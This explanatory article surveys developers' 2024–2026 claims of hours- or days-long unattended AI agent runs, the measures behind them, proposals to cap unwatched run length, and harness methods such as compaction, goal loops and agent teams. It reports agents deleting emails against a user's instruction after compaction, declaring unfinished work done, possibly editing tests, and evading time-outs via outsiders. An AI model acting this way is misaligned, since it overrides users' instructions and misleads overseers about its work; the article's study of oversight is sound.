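# Developer claims of hours-long autonomous AI agent runs, the demand behind them, and voluntary limits on run length

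## What an unattended agent run is and why its length matters

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it. The tools are ordinary software for running commands, editing files, opening web pages or sending messages. Since 2024, the companies that develop these models have advertised agents that work unattended for hours, then for a day, then for as long as the customer leaves them on. Customers like this because they can hand over a whole job without supervising it. Some people who study AI safety worry that mistakes will go uncorrected because no one is watching, and one remedy they have suggested is to limit how long an agent may work before a person checks on it.

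Researchers have never settled what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and quotes two current industry definitions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them as systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition is more useful for questions of run length because it describes the mechanism rather than what the customer gets. *What an AI Agent Actually Is* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Caimito Agile Life, lists the parts of that mechanism. A program calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and some form of memory, restricts what it may do, and has a rule for when to stop.

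### The loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Suppose the owner of a web shop types, "Customers in Norway see the wrong delivery date. Fix it." The harness sends the model this message and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format that requests a search of the shop's code for the words "delivery date". The model cannot search the code itself, so the harness runs the search and adds the result, three file names, to the record of the conversation. Then it sends the whole record back to the model.

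In its next tool call, the model opens one of the files and finds a function that skips German public holidays for every country. In two more calls, it edits the function to pick the holidays by country and runs the shop's automatic tests. Two tests fail because the new Norwegian list lacks 17 May, the national day. The model makes another edit and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then writes a message explaining what was wrong and what changed. Because the message contains no tool call, the harness stops the loop and shows the message to the owner. The job took six tool calls and perhaps two minutes.

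This loop has no built-in length. Each pass sends the model a new request with a longer record attached, and the passes continue as long as the model's replies contain tool calls and the harness executes them. The record eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, but a harness can shorten the record, a step called compaction, so that work can continue. How long an agent runs therefore depends on the task, the model and a setting that a programmer chose.

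The harness also controls whether a person is involved during a run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, describes three common arrangements. The agent may have to ask before each action that could have consequences, show its results before committing them, or run freely until a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation, stops it. On this view, autonomy is a harness setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise separates autonomy from ability, since a very capable agent still acts with little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to auto-approve. A duration limit would be another such setting, triggered by elapsed time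 or the number of steps.

### Turns, runs and five kinds of hours

A turn begins with a person's message and ends when the agent stops or asks something, or when the person interrupts it. The repair of the delivery date was a single turn. A run is all the work an agent does on one assignment, which may take many turns and several context windows. A run, or part of one, is unattended when no person is watching or approving actions. This can also happen during the day. Somebody who has switched on auto-approve and is answering email in another window has left the agent unattended, although no log would show it. A background agent works on its own machine or in the cloud while the user does something else, so most of its work is unattended by design.

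People use "hours of autonomy" to mean at least five quantities, which can differ widely for the same job. Suppose a programmer asks an agent at 5 p.m. on a Monday to move a company's billing software to a new database. She watches for half an hour and leaves. At 6 p.m. the agent starts three helper agents, which work alongside it for two hours and finish. At 8 p.m. the main agent finds two conflicting rules for rounding currency, stops, and asks which one applies. Nobody answers until 7 a.m., when the programmer comes back, picks a rule, and stays at her screen until the agent finishes at 9 a.m. A skilled programmer working alone would have needed three eight-hour days.

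| Quantity | What it counts | The billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From request to finished result, waiting included | 16 hours |
| Active running time | Clock time during which at least one agent was working | 5 hours |
| Time with no person watching | The part of the active running time that nobody watched | 2.5 hours |
| Agent-hours | Running time added up over all the agents | 11 hours |
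| Human task time | What a skilled person would need for the same job | 24 hours |

An advertiser could quote any of these figures without lying, and could even say that the agent worked through to the next morning on a job in which it sat idle for eleven hours. The figures also change independently. A model that runs twice as fast shortens the active running time but not the human task time. Adding helpers reduces the active time but leaves the agent-hours about the same. If the programmer leaves half an hour earlier, only the unwatched time changes.

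Human task time causes the most confusion, because the best-known measure of agents' ability uses it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this is not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent far less. METR does limit the time and the amount of text processed in its test runs, but that limit is separate from the time horizon. Adding up small jobs doesn't produce a long horizon either, so a large total of agent-hours may include no long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand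 times, because a thousand people could split them.

Developers' usage records come closer to measuring elapsed time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the duration of turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason. The billing job would count as two turns by this method, one lasting three hours and the other two. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy because faster models and parallel helpers shorten turns, more ambitious requests lengthen them, and the measurement shows only the net result. The company also warns against comparing its figures directly with METR's, which describe task difficulty.

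### The case for a limit

The published safety proposals would have developers cap how long an agent works before a person checks on it, so that errors and unwanted plans have less time to build up. This would in effect restore a limit that was once normal for AI systems. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Eric Drexler, a researcher on the future of technology, described the AI systems of the day as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". An agent that runs until somebody switches it off does not fit that description.

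A run's length matters partly because each additional action is another chance for error. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues observe in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that agents often have to execute long sequences of correct actions, so even rare failures compound. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance that n actions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of 100 actions has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, a run of 1,000 has about a 37% chance, and a run of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

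This is too pessimistic for coding, because agents repair many of their own errors, as with the failing tests in the web shop. But tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. If the owner had meant the date the parcel leaves the warehouse, the wrong repair might have passed every test, and an agent with eight more hours to run would have spent them building on it. A person who checks the work every k actions doesn't make the agent more reliable. But if that person notices the errors, the checks limit the number that can build up unseen to about pk on average, and prevent the wasted work that would have been based on them.

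Shavit and colleagues propose in the white paper that system deployers, the companies that build products on a model, can make agents periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. Deployers must weigh this against the lost usefulness. Shavit and colleagues also expect hard-coded restrictions to become less effective as agents become more capable, since an agent might persuade an outsider, for instance by email, to take the forbidden action. An agent could evade a time-out in the same way if it could get someone else to continue the work.

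Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, drew a similar idea from the history of the internet in a Lawfare podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). Every packet of data on the internet carries a "time to live", which limits how many hops it can make before a router discards it, so that misdirected packets do not circulate forever. Zittrain wants the equivalent for agents, which would stop after a certain number of steps until a human restarted them. People could also see the number and ask what an agent labelled with a million steps is for. He is worried less about errors than about abandonment. Somebody could pay for ten years of computing, start an agent and lose interest, and the agent would keep running with nobody answerable for it. A step limit would at least provide a regular check that someone still wants the agent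 to run.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a related technical framework for agents that start up periodically when no user is present. It separates the owner's long-term authorization from a short-lived permission that the system reissues for each cycle under the latest rules. This keeps an old permission from outliving a change of policy, and the owner can revoke it. But because the software renews the permission, an agent could go through a thousand cycles without anyone looking at its work.

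Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research in Tokyo makes the fullest argument for a limit in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). Osogami is concerned with catastrophes, up to human extinction, and argues that the risk lies in long sequences of actions. Designers can exclude plainly dangerous actions, so any single action is harmless in normal conditions and a handful is not much worse. But thousands or millions of optimized actions might gradually move the world into a state where the next ordinary action does harm. Regulators cannot monitor the state of the whole world, but they can count an agent's actions. Osogami therefore proposes that an agent may take T actions in a row once there is sufficient evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, it must stop, or consult a human and continue under supervision.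 Developers or deployers would submit this "Autonomy Limit" to a regulator, along with a list of permitted actions and the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami's limit would be compulsory, but the same reasoning could support a voluntary one.

Osogami claims only that dangerous sequences are more numerous among longer ones, not that a longer sequence is always more dangerous. The weak point is the evidence from shorter sequences. With just ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 different sequences of twenty steps, so a record of "all" shorter sequences can never be more than a sample. Osogami's introduction also mentions agents that might behave harmlessly until a predetermined date. For such an agent, good conduct over T − 1 steps is little evidence of how it will behave at the next. The limit would still restrict what the agent could do between checks, but its good conduct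 would be poor grounds for raising the limit later. Osogami accepts that the approach would slow the growth of autonomy and says that this is intended.

The safety argument supports limiting the number of actions taken while nobody is watching, summed over every agent on the job. A limit on elapsed time would have counted the billing job's eleven idle hours. A limit on each agent's running time is easy to evade, because a new agent can take over when the old one reaches its limit. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, as one graph, but admits to having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Any limit in hours also becomes looser as models speed up, because they can do more work in the same time. Early in 2026, Anthropic released a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. Hours are a rough substitute for counting actions,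 but customers and regulators can understand them without explanation.

A limit also does nothing if the reviewer does not take in what the agent has done. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, warns that the quality of review falls when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure, and Shavit and colleagues fear that approval will become a "rubber stamp". One answer is to ask for approval less often but require more of the reviewer. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes a "leash" under which an AI must get approval before any consequential action, and the human must understand the reasons for it, if necessary by passing a quiz. The agent then stops when the stakes require it, however long it has been running.

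Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate any particular pattern of oversight. Its experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, so it thinks a rule that people must approve everything would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. What matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This is a strong argument against requiring approval of every action, but a much weaker one against requiring a stop every few hours. The programmer watching her screen on Tuesday morning could intervene whenever she liked, so a compulsory pause would have helped her little. At half past seven on Monday evening, nobody was in a position to intervene, and someone came back only because the agent asked a question about rounding.

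A voluntary limit lasts only while those who set it are willing to lose revenue, and they lose more with every customer who would pay for work done overnight. Shavit and colleagues foresaw similar pressure on monitoring, which deployers in competitive markets have reason to cut so they can charge less than their rivals. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* expected "a lot of pressure" to get rid of the leash because it would slow things down.

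## What developers announced, 2024 to 2026

The earliest advertisements for autonomous agents gave no running time. Companies then advertised runs of minutes, followed by several hours by May 2025 and more than a day by that autumn. In 2026 they advertised agents that run with no stated end. In the newest launches, developers mostly promote speed, and when they mention hours, they often do so to show how quickly an agent finished a job. Most of the figures are supported only by the developer's own statements.

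### Minutes, then seven hours

In March 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, said it could handle engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions" but did not say how long they would take. Other early agents ran for only minutes at a time. Hawley (2025), in *Replit Secures $250M Funding & Launches Agent 3 AI Tool*, reported that earlier releases of Replit's app-building agent worked independently for 2 to 20 minutes. Even in 2025, jobs given to the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

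Hours-long runs became a selling point on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude 4*, the company said the model could "work continuously for several hours" on tasks of thousands of steps. Anthropic also reported that a refactor, a restructuring of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, had run "independently for 7 hours" at one customer, the online retailer Rakuten. Yusuke Kaji, Rakuten's general manager for AI, put it at "nearly seven hours" in a quotation that Anthropic also published.

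The rounding is harmless, but Anthropic also did not name the project at the launch or report what became of the code, which matters more. Fortune (2025) also got the example from Anthropic, so its coverage did not independently confirm it. VentureBeat claimed more than either Anthropic or Kaji, telling readers that the model could keep its focus "throughout an entire workday" and take on day-long projects, whereas Kaji had described one job that took less than seven hours.

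OpenAI matched the figure on 15 September 2025 with GPT-5-Codex, a version of its GPT-5 model for coding. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI reported having seen the model work independently for "more than 7 hours at a time" during testing, fixing failed tests and eventually delivering a successful implementation. This claim is stronger than Anthropic's because it includes the result, but OpenAI didn't show such a run either. It did give the size of one large job from its refactoring tests, a change to 232 files of the open-source program Gitea, but didn't link that job to the seven-hour runs.

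OpenAI also published measurements, mostly of text rather than time. It ranked its employees' turns by how many tokens (word fragments) the model had generated. In the smallest tenth of turns, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the largest tenth, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. The seven-hour runs, which presumably came from the top of that range, were not normal sessions.

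In the same month, Replit (2025) offered "up to 200 minutes" of autonomous work in its Agent 3, "with Live Monitoring". This was the maximum for a product on sale, and customers could watch the agent work. Anthropic and OpenAI reported runs more than twice as long, but those were the longest that they or a customer had seen.

### The thirty hours of Claude Sonnet 4.5

On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cited a figure of thirty hours. The company, a customer and the press all used that number, but to make different claims.

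In a single sentence of *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic said it had "observed [the model] maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. This implies at least one session of that length. The sentence doesn't specify what the tasks were, whether they involved coding or whether the model finished them, and "maintaining focus" isn't a measured quantity. Anthropic did not state whether it was counting elapsed time or running time, how many agents took part, whether people answered questions along the way, or how many other sessions lost focus. It did not call the work autonomous. The same launch included new features for editing the context and storing notes, which Anthropic said let agents "run even longer", so the session's length may be partly due to the harness rather than the model.

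A customer quoted further down the same page makes a stronger claim, that the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding" and lets engineers get through months of architectural work in much less time. The quotation describes autonomous coding, but the thirty hours need not be one run. They could be one agent running for thirty hours or several agents' combined time, such as six agents working for five hours each. On a loose reading, the figure could also mean work that would take a person thirty hours. Anthropic also chose which customers to quote, and it had no reason to include one whose agent failed after a few hours.

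Reporters then stated the claim more strongly. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* presented something Anthropic had observed as something the model can do, and added "on its own", which is not in Anthropic's sentence. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reported that, according to the company, the model had run for thirty hours "with minimal oversight while building an entire software application". This account implies some oversight, but it does include a finished product. Other press reports described the product as a chat application of about 11,000 lines of code. Anthropic's launch post mentions neither the application nor the line count, and Anthropic released no code or log with it.

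The line count is weaker evidence for the thirty hours than it seems. At a rough guess of ten tokens per line and fifty tokens per second, a model could write 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes. The rest of the time must have gone to reading, reasoning, testing, rewriting and waiting, but an outsider can't tell how much went to each. Nor can an outsider tell from the line count whether the application worked or how much of the code an engineer would have kept.

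Axios and Nolan both compared the thirty hours with seven for Opus 4, and Nolan wrote that the older model could work alone for "only seven hours". But seven hours was the length of one job at Rakuten, and nobody had shown that Opus 4 couldn't run longer. If the two figures measured the same thing, run length would have more than quadrupled in four months. Anthropic told Axios that its new models handle tasks twice as complex every six months, or about 1.6 times as complex every four months. By the company's own account, the advertised hours were growing much faster than the difficulty of the work.

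### Days, weeks and no stated end

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported runs of more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, alongside a trimmed and sped-up video of the model at work. Two weeks later, the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised long runs but did not report one. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) introduced agents for programming, security and computer operations that "work for hours or days without constant intervention", which still allows for a good deal of intervention. According to GeekWire, the AWS vice president Deepak Singh said that a customer could go to sleep and find in the morning that the agent had "completed a bunch of tasks". That description would also fit an agent that worked through a queue of short tasks.

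In early 2026, the largest claims came from engineers describing their own experiments. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that hundreds of agents at the coding company Cursor had worked on a web browser for close to a week, and that another project had taken more than three weeks. Cursor's chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post drew over six million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. At Anthropic, Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described sixteen agents that took two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions.

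Lin also treated running time as something to get right rather than maximize. Lin said Cursor's agents "occasionally run for far too long", but also criticized Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for tending to stop early and hand back control, which a customer who wanted to be consulted might have preferred.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without giving a number of hours, writing only that the model "sustains agentic tasks for longer". In another testimonial, which Bathgate quoted in the trade publication ITPro, Rakuten's Kaji said the model had closed 13 issues (reported faults or requests) in a single day and assigned 12 more to the right people, in an organization of about fifty. Nine months earlier, Kaji had reported hours of coding rather than finished work.

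OpenAI changed the unit in another way, by describing elapsed time. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), published on 16 April 2026, announced an update that let OpenAI's coding agent schedule future work for itself and resume a task later, "potentially across days or weeks". The agent may be inactive for most of that time. If it checks on a project for five minutes every morning for three weeks, it runs for a total of an hour and three quarters. Six days later, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described agents that teams share and that run in the cloud, "so they can keep working even when you're not". OpenAI gave no duration for these agents. They serve a team for as long as the team wants them, so there is no single job whose length it could have quoted.

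Anthropic resumed advertising long runs in June with Claude Fable 5. The company states on its product page, *Claude Fable*, that in a suitable harness the model "can work for days at a time", planning in stages, delegating to other agents and checking its own work.

A month later OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) said that it would "stay with a project for hours if needed". That is shorter than the days claimed for Fable, but ChatGPT Work was for people outside programming, and it came with Scheduled Tasks, which carry on while the user is away. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT Work turned a first conversation with a sales prospect into a tailored demonstration "within 24 hours", a process that normally takes weeks. A salesperson, a solutions architect and a technical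 team also worked on it, so the 24 hours measure how fast the customer got a result, not how long the agent ran.

### Whether the newest launches still advertise hours

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised time saved, not run length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, against roughly 75 for its predecessor, and scored higher. Some of the new features support long runs. Astra can keep searchable notes when its context window fills, and it can ask the user a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer. OpenAI mentioned long sessions when describing these features but did not say how long they could last. Press coverage did not focus on run length either. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* covered artificial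 general intelligence, cybersecurity and whether people could still monitor the model, without mentioning hours.

Chinese developers made similar claims that autumn. According to China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026), Moonshot AI recommended its Kimi K3.1 Pro for "long-horizon agent tasks" without specifying a length, and MiniMax promoted M3.1 Flash as nearly three times faster than its predecessor, with agent tasks 70% cheaper.

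On 31 October 2026, DeepSeek described an experimental "super-agent". An internal version already runs continuously. When employees mention a software problem in a group chat, the agent can start work without being asked, try to reproduce the fault and look for a fix. DeepSeek argued that human attention had become the bottleneck because users must keep switching between conversations to give instructions. It called the system an engineering exploration and has not put it into a product. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told a newspaper that agents still needed to become more reliable and better at long tasks before large-scale adoption.

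The next Claude launch, on 9 November 2026, did include a number of hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among its achievements a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line, "in 30 hours". Anthropic had advertised Sonnet 4.5 with the same number thirteen months earlier, when theLENGTH of the run was what impressed. Thirty hours is impressively short for this task, because the proof fills more than a hundred pages and rests on decades of earlier mathematics. Anthropic also advertised output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, at a lower price.

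One demonstration still presented a long run as an achievement in itself. 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, described an Anthropic video in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 subagents continuously for eight days, producing an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Eight days is the elapsed time, and with that many subagents the total agent-hours may have been many times greater. 余 compared Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on test scores and efficiency, but not on run length.

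Developers had good reason to lose interest in run length. A harness can keep any model running, so a long run no longer distinguishes one company's model from another's. Customers who pay by the token also gain nothing from a job that takes longer than necessary.

### The announcements side by side

In the table, "description" means that the company described what a product can do without documenting a particular run.

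| Date | Developer and product | Stated length | Task | Who made the statement | Evidence released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mar 2024 | Cognition, Devin | None | Software engineering | Company: Wu | Demonstration videos; 13.86% of issues solved on a coding benchmark |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Several hours | Long-running tasks | Company | Benchmark scores; no run documented |
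| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 7 hours | Refactor of an unnamed open-source project | Customer: Rakuten | Quotation |
| Sept 2025 | Replit, Agent 3 | Up to 200 minutes | Building apps | Company | Description |
| 15 Sept 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5-Codex | More than 7 hours | "Large, complex tasks" | Company | Token-use figures; no run documented |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | "Complex, multi-step tasks" | Company | No task, log or code |
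| 29 Sept 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30+ hours | Coding | Customer | Quotation |
| 19 Nov 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Internal evaluation tasks | Company | Shortened video of a refactor |
| Dec 2025 | Amazon, frontier agents | Hours or days | Programming, security, operations | Company | Description |
| Jan 2026 | Cursor, experimental agents | Close to a week; over three weeks | Web browser; migration of Cursor's own code | Staff: Lin | Browser source code; picture of the proposed code change |
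| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "Longer", no number | Agent tasks in general | Company | Benchmark scores, customer comments |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, team of 16 agents | Two weeks | C compiler | Staff: Carlini | Source code, cost, list of limitations |
| 16 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, Codex | "Potentially across days or weeks" | Long-term tasks, with pauses | Company | Description |
| 22 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, workspace agents | No stated end | Reports, code, messages | Company | Description |
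| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Days at a time | Large coding and office projects | Company | Description |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Work | "Hours if needed" | Office work | Company | Customer and in-house examples |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None | Computer use, professional work | Company | Time per task on a benchmark |
| Oct 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None | "Long-horizon agent tasks" | Company, through China Daily | Description |
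| 31 Oct 2026 | DeepSeek, super-agent (internal) | Continuous | Finding and fixing software faults | Company, through China Daily | Description |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 30 hours | Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Company | Stated as a test result |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Eight days | Operating system | Company, through 余 | Demonstration video |

Cursor released the code its agents wrote for the browser, and Anthropic released the code its agents wrote for the compiler. The engineers who ran these projects described them under their own names and wrote openly about the faults. Lin noted that Cursor's three-week migration "still needs careful review". The launch posts for new models contain much less that readers can check.

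In August 2025, a developer could have promised to stop every run after 24 hours without withdrawing any advertised claim. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had all advertised longer runs, so the same promise would have conflicted with their advertising. A 24-hour limit on each run would barely restrict an agent that wakes itself for a few minutes a day, even if it did so for years.

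## How software keeps a model working for hours

On a long job, the record that the harness sends to the model outgrows the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs on two current agent tests average several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold. Older agents that reached the limit either failed or dropped the oldest part of the record, which contained the original request.

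A larger window only postpones the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls each token less accurately as the window fills. The model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and it saw fewer long texts than short ones in training. Engineers therefore try to keep the record short even when the window has room for more.

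### Compaction

The usual remedy is to have the model summarize its own work. When the record reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the window, the harness adds an instruction to pause and write a summary. *RECAP* (2026) prints one such instruction in full, which calls for "a handoff summary for another agent" covering progress and decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The harness then deletes the history and starts a new context with the original request, the summary, and the latest action with its result. Claude Code also keeps the five files the agent opened most recently. A less drastic method deletes only the output of old tool calls, which the model rarely needs again.

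At first, models summarized their earlier work only because a prompt told them to. In November 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows. The Codex harness compacts the session each time it nears the context limit, until the task is finished. According to OpenAI, this allows coherent work over millions of tokens. OpenAI did not explain the training. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor has its Composer model write summaries during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A summary that omits something important should then lead to a worse result and a smaller reward.

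Salle and colleagues tested how much compaction hurts performance by running several models in one harness with five compaction methods. Compacting early or late made no measurable difference for the two models with million-token context windows that compacted often enough to judge. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on a test of replicating research papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more. No method did better than a plain summary, not even one that saved the whole history to disk.

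Compaction harmed agents' retention of rules much more than their scores. One of the tests forbids agents to copy the program they are meant to rebuild, use the internet, or submit unoriginal work. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. An agent can reread its code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

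In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that an agent can violate a user's instruction after compaction. Prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails, they asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

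The inbox agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than the best current models. But GPT-5.4-mini was also erratic in the wider tests, retaining between 6.7% and 98% of such instructions depending on the setting. A separate program that copied out the user's constraints and attached them to each summary preserved over 90%. Summaries tend to lose instructions like "Stop and ask me after four hours", so a duration limit belongs in the harness's code.

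Compaction also failed to fix a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Anthropic advertised as able to run for thirty hours. An engineer at Anthropic found that the model began wrapping up its work as it approached what it identified as its context limit. The company calls this behavior "context anxiety". The engineer's team had to clear the context and start a new agent with a written handoff. The behavior disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* called the resets "dead weight" for that model.

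### Notes, plans and version history

Whatever the agent writes to a file survives compaction, because the agent can reopen the file in its next context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares a long job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In the first session, the agent sets up the project from the user's request. It writes a script that starts the software, a progress log, and a list of the features the request implies. It also saves a first version in Git, a program that records changes and can restore earlier versions. In each later session, the agent reads the log and the Git history, works on one feature, and leaves clean code and an updated log for the next session.

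The list for a copy of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. The company introduced the list because Opus 4.5, even with compaction, went wrong in two ways. The model tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving the next session with half-written code whose purpose was unclear. Later in a project, the model would start a new session, find that much of the work existed, and declare the job done. The list makes this second mistake harder to make by showing which features still fail.

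Notes can also grow so long that they cause the problem they were meant to solve. kiankyars (2026), a developer who ran a small team of coding agents, ended up with a 490-line progress file. Cursor told its agents to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, and later set a line limit for their shared handbook. A false entry is worse than a long one because a new session can check it only against the code.

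Anthropic's hosted agent service also keeps a log of every event outside both the context window and the harness. If the harness crashes, which could once have ended an overnight run, a new harness loads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also use the log to look up information that compaction removed.

### Tests and goal loops

An agent that works for hours needs a way to tell whether it has finished. In programming, tests usually serve this purpose. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the software company LangChain raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 52.8 to 66.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by changing only the harness. The largest part of the gain came from requiring the agent to run its checks. Under the old harness, it had written a solution, reread it, decided it looked right, and stopped.

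JR Academy, a training company, points out in its guide to Anthropic's method that tests can pass while the product is broken. The code behind a button may work although the button does nothing, so the agent has to click through the finished program in a browser. The agent may also try to change the test. Anthropic's prompt forbids agents to remove or edit items on the feature list and lets them change only the field that records a pass, though the agent still judges its own work. Anthropic stores the list in JSON, a strict data format, because it found the model less likely to overwrite JSON files improperly.

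Even with good tests, models often stop early. Developers got around this with a script, nicknamed the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, that restarts the agent whenever it stops. OpenAI then built the loop into Codex as the /goal command. Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the harness inserts another prompt at the end of each turn until the agent judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the user's text serves as both the request and the test of completion. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex can work this way for many hours, as a background task "you don't need to monitor".

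Claude Code has a command of the same name, but a second, smaller model makes the decision. After each turn, this model reads the goal and the conversation and judges whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent receives the reason and continues. Otherwise, the loop ends. The harness also stops the loop when the agent goes several turns without using a tool. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the judging model runs no commands and opens no files. It relies on what the agent has put into the conversation, so a false report of a test result could lead to a wrong verdict.

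Users can add a limit to the goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the judging model applies by reading the conversation. Closing and resuming the session resets the turn count and timer. The goal command removes the pause after each turn, and auto-approve removes the pause before each action. With both switched on, the agent may work unattended until it meets the goal, hits an error it can't get past or exhausts the customer's allowance.

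### Planners, workers and reviewers

Cursor's engineers began their browser project with a single agent, Opus 4.5, which they repeatedly told to keep going. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that it lost track of the plan, stopped to declare success when it was far from finished, and got stuck on details. Lin later explained that one agent has to hold the overall goal, its current position and the details of the code in the same context, and attention to one leaves less for the others.

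Cursor's first team of agents did no better. Agents of equal rank chose their own tasks from a shared file, which each had to lock while editing. They failed to release the locks, and twenty agents did about as much work as one to three. They also avoided hard tasks because none was responsible for the whole project. Cursor next put one agent in charge of planning, supervising, reviewing and merging. This agent paused at random, did not assign enough work and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs.

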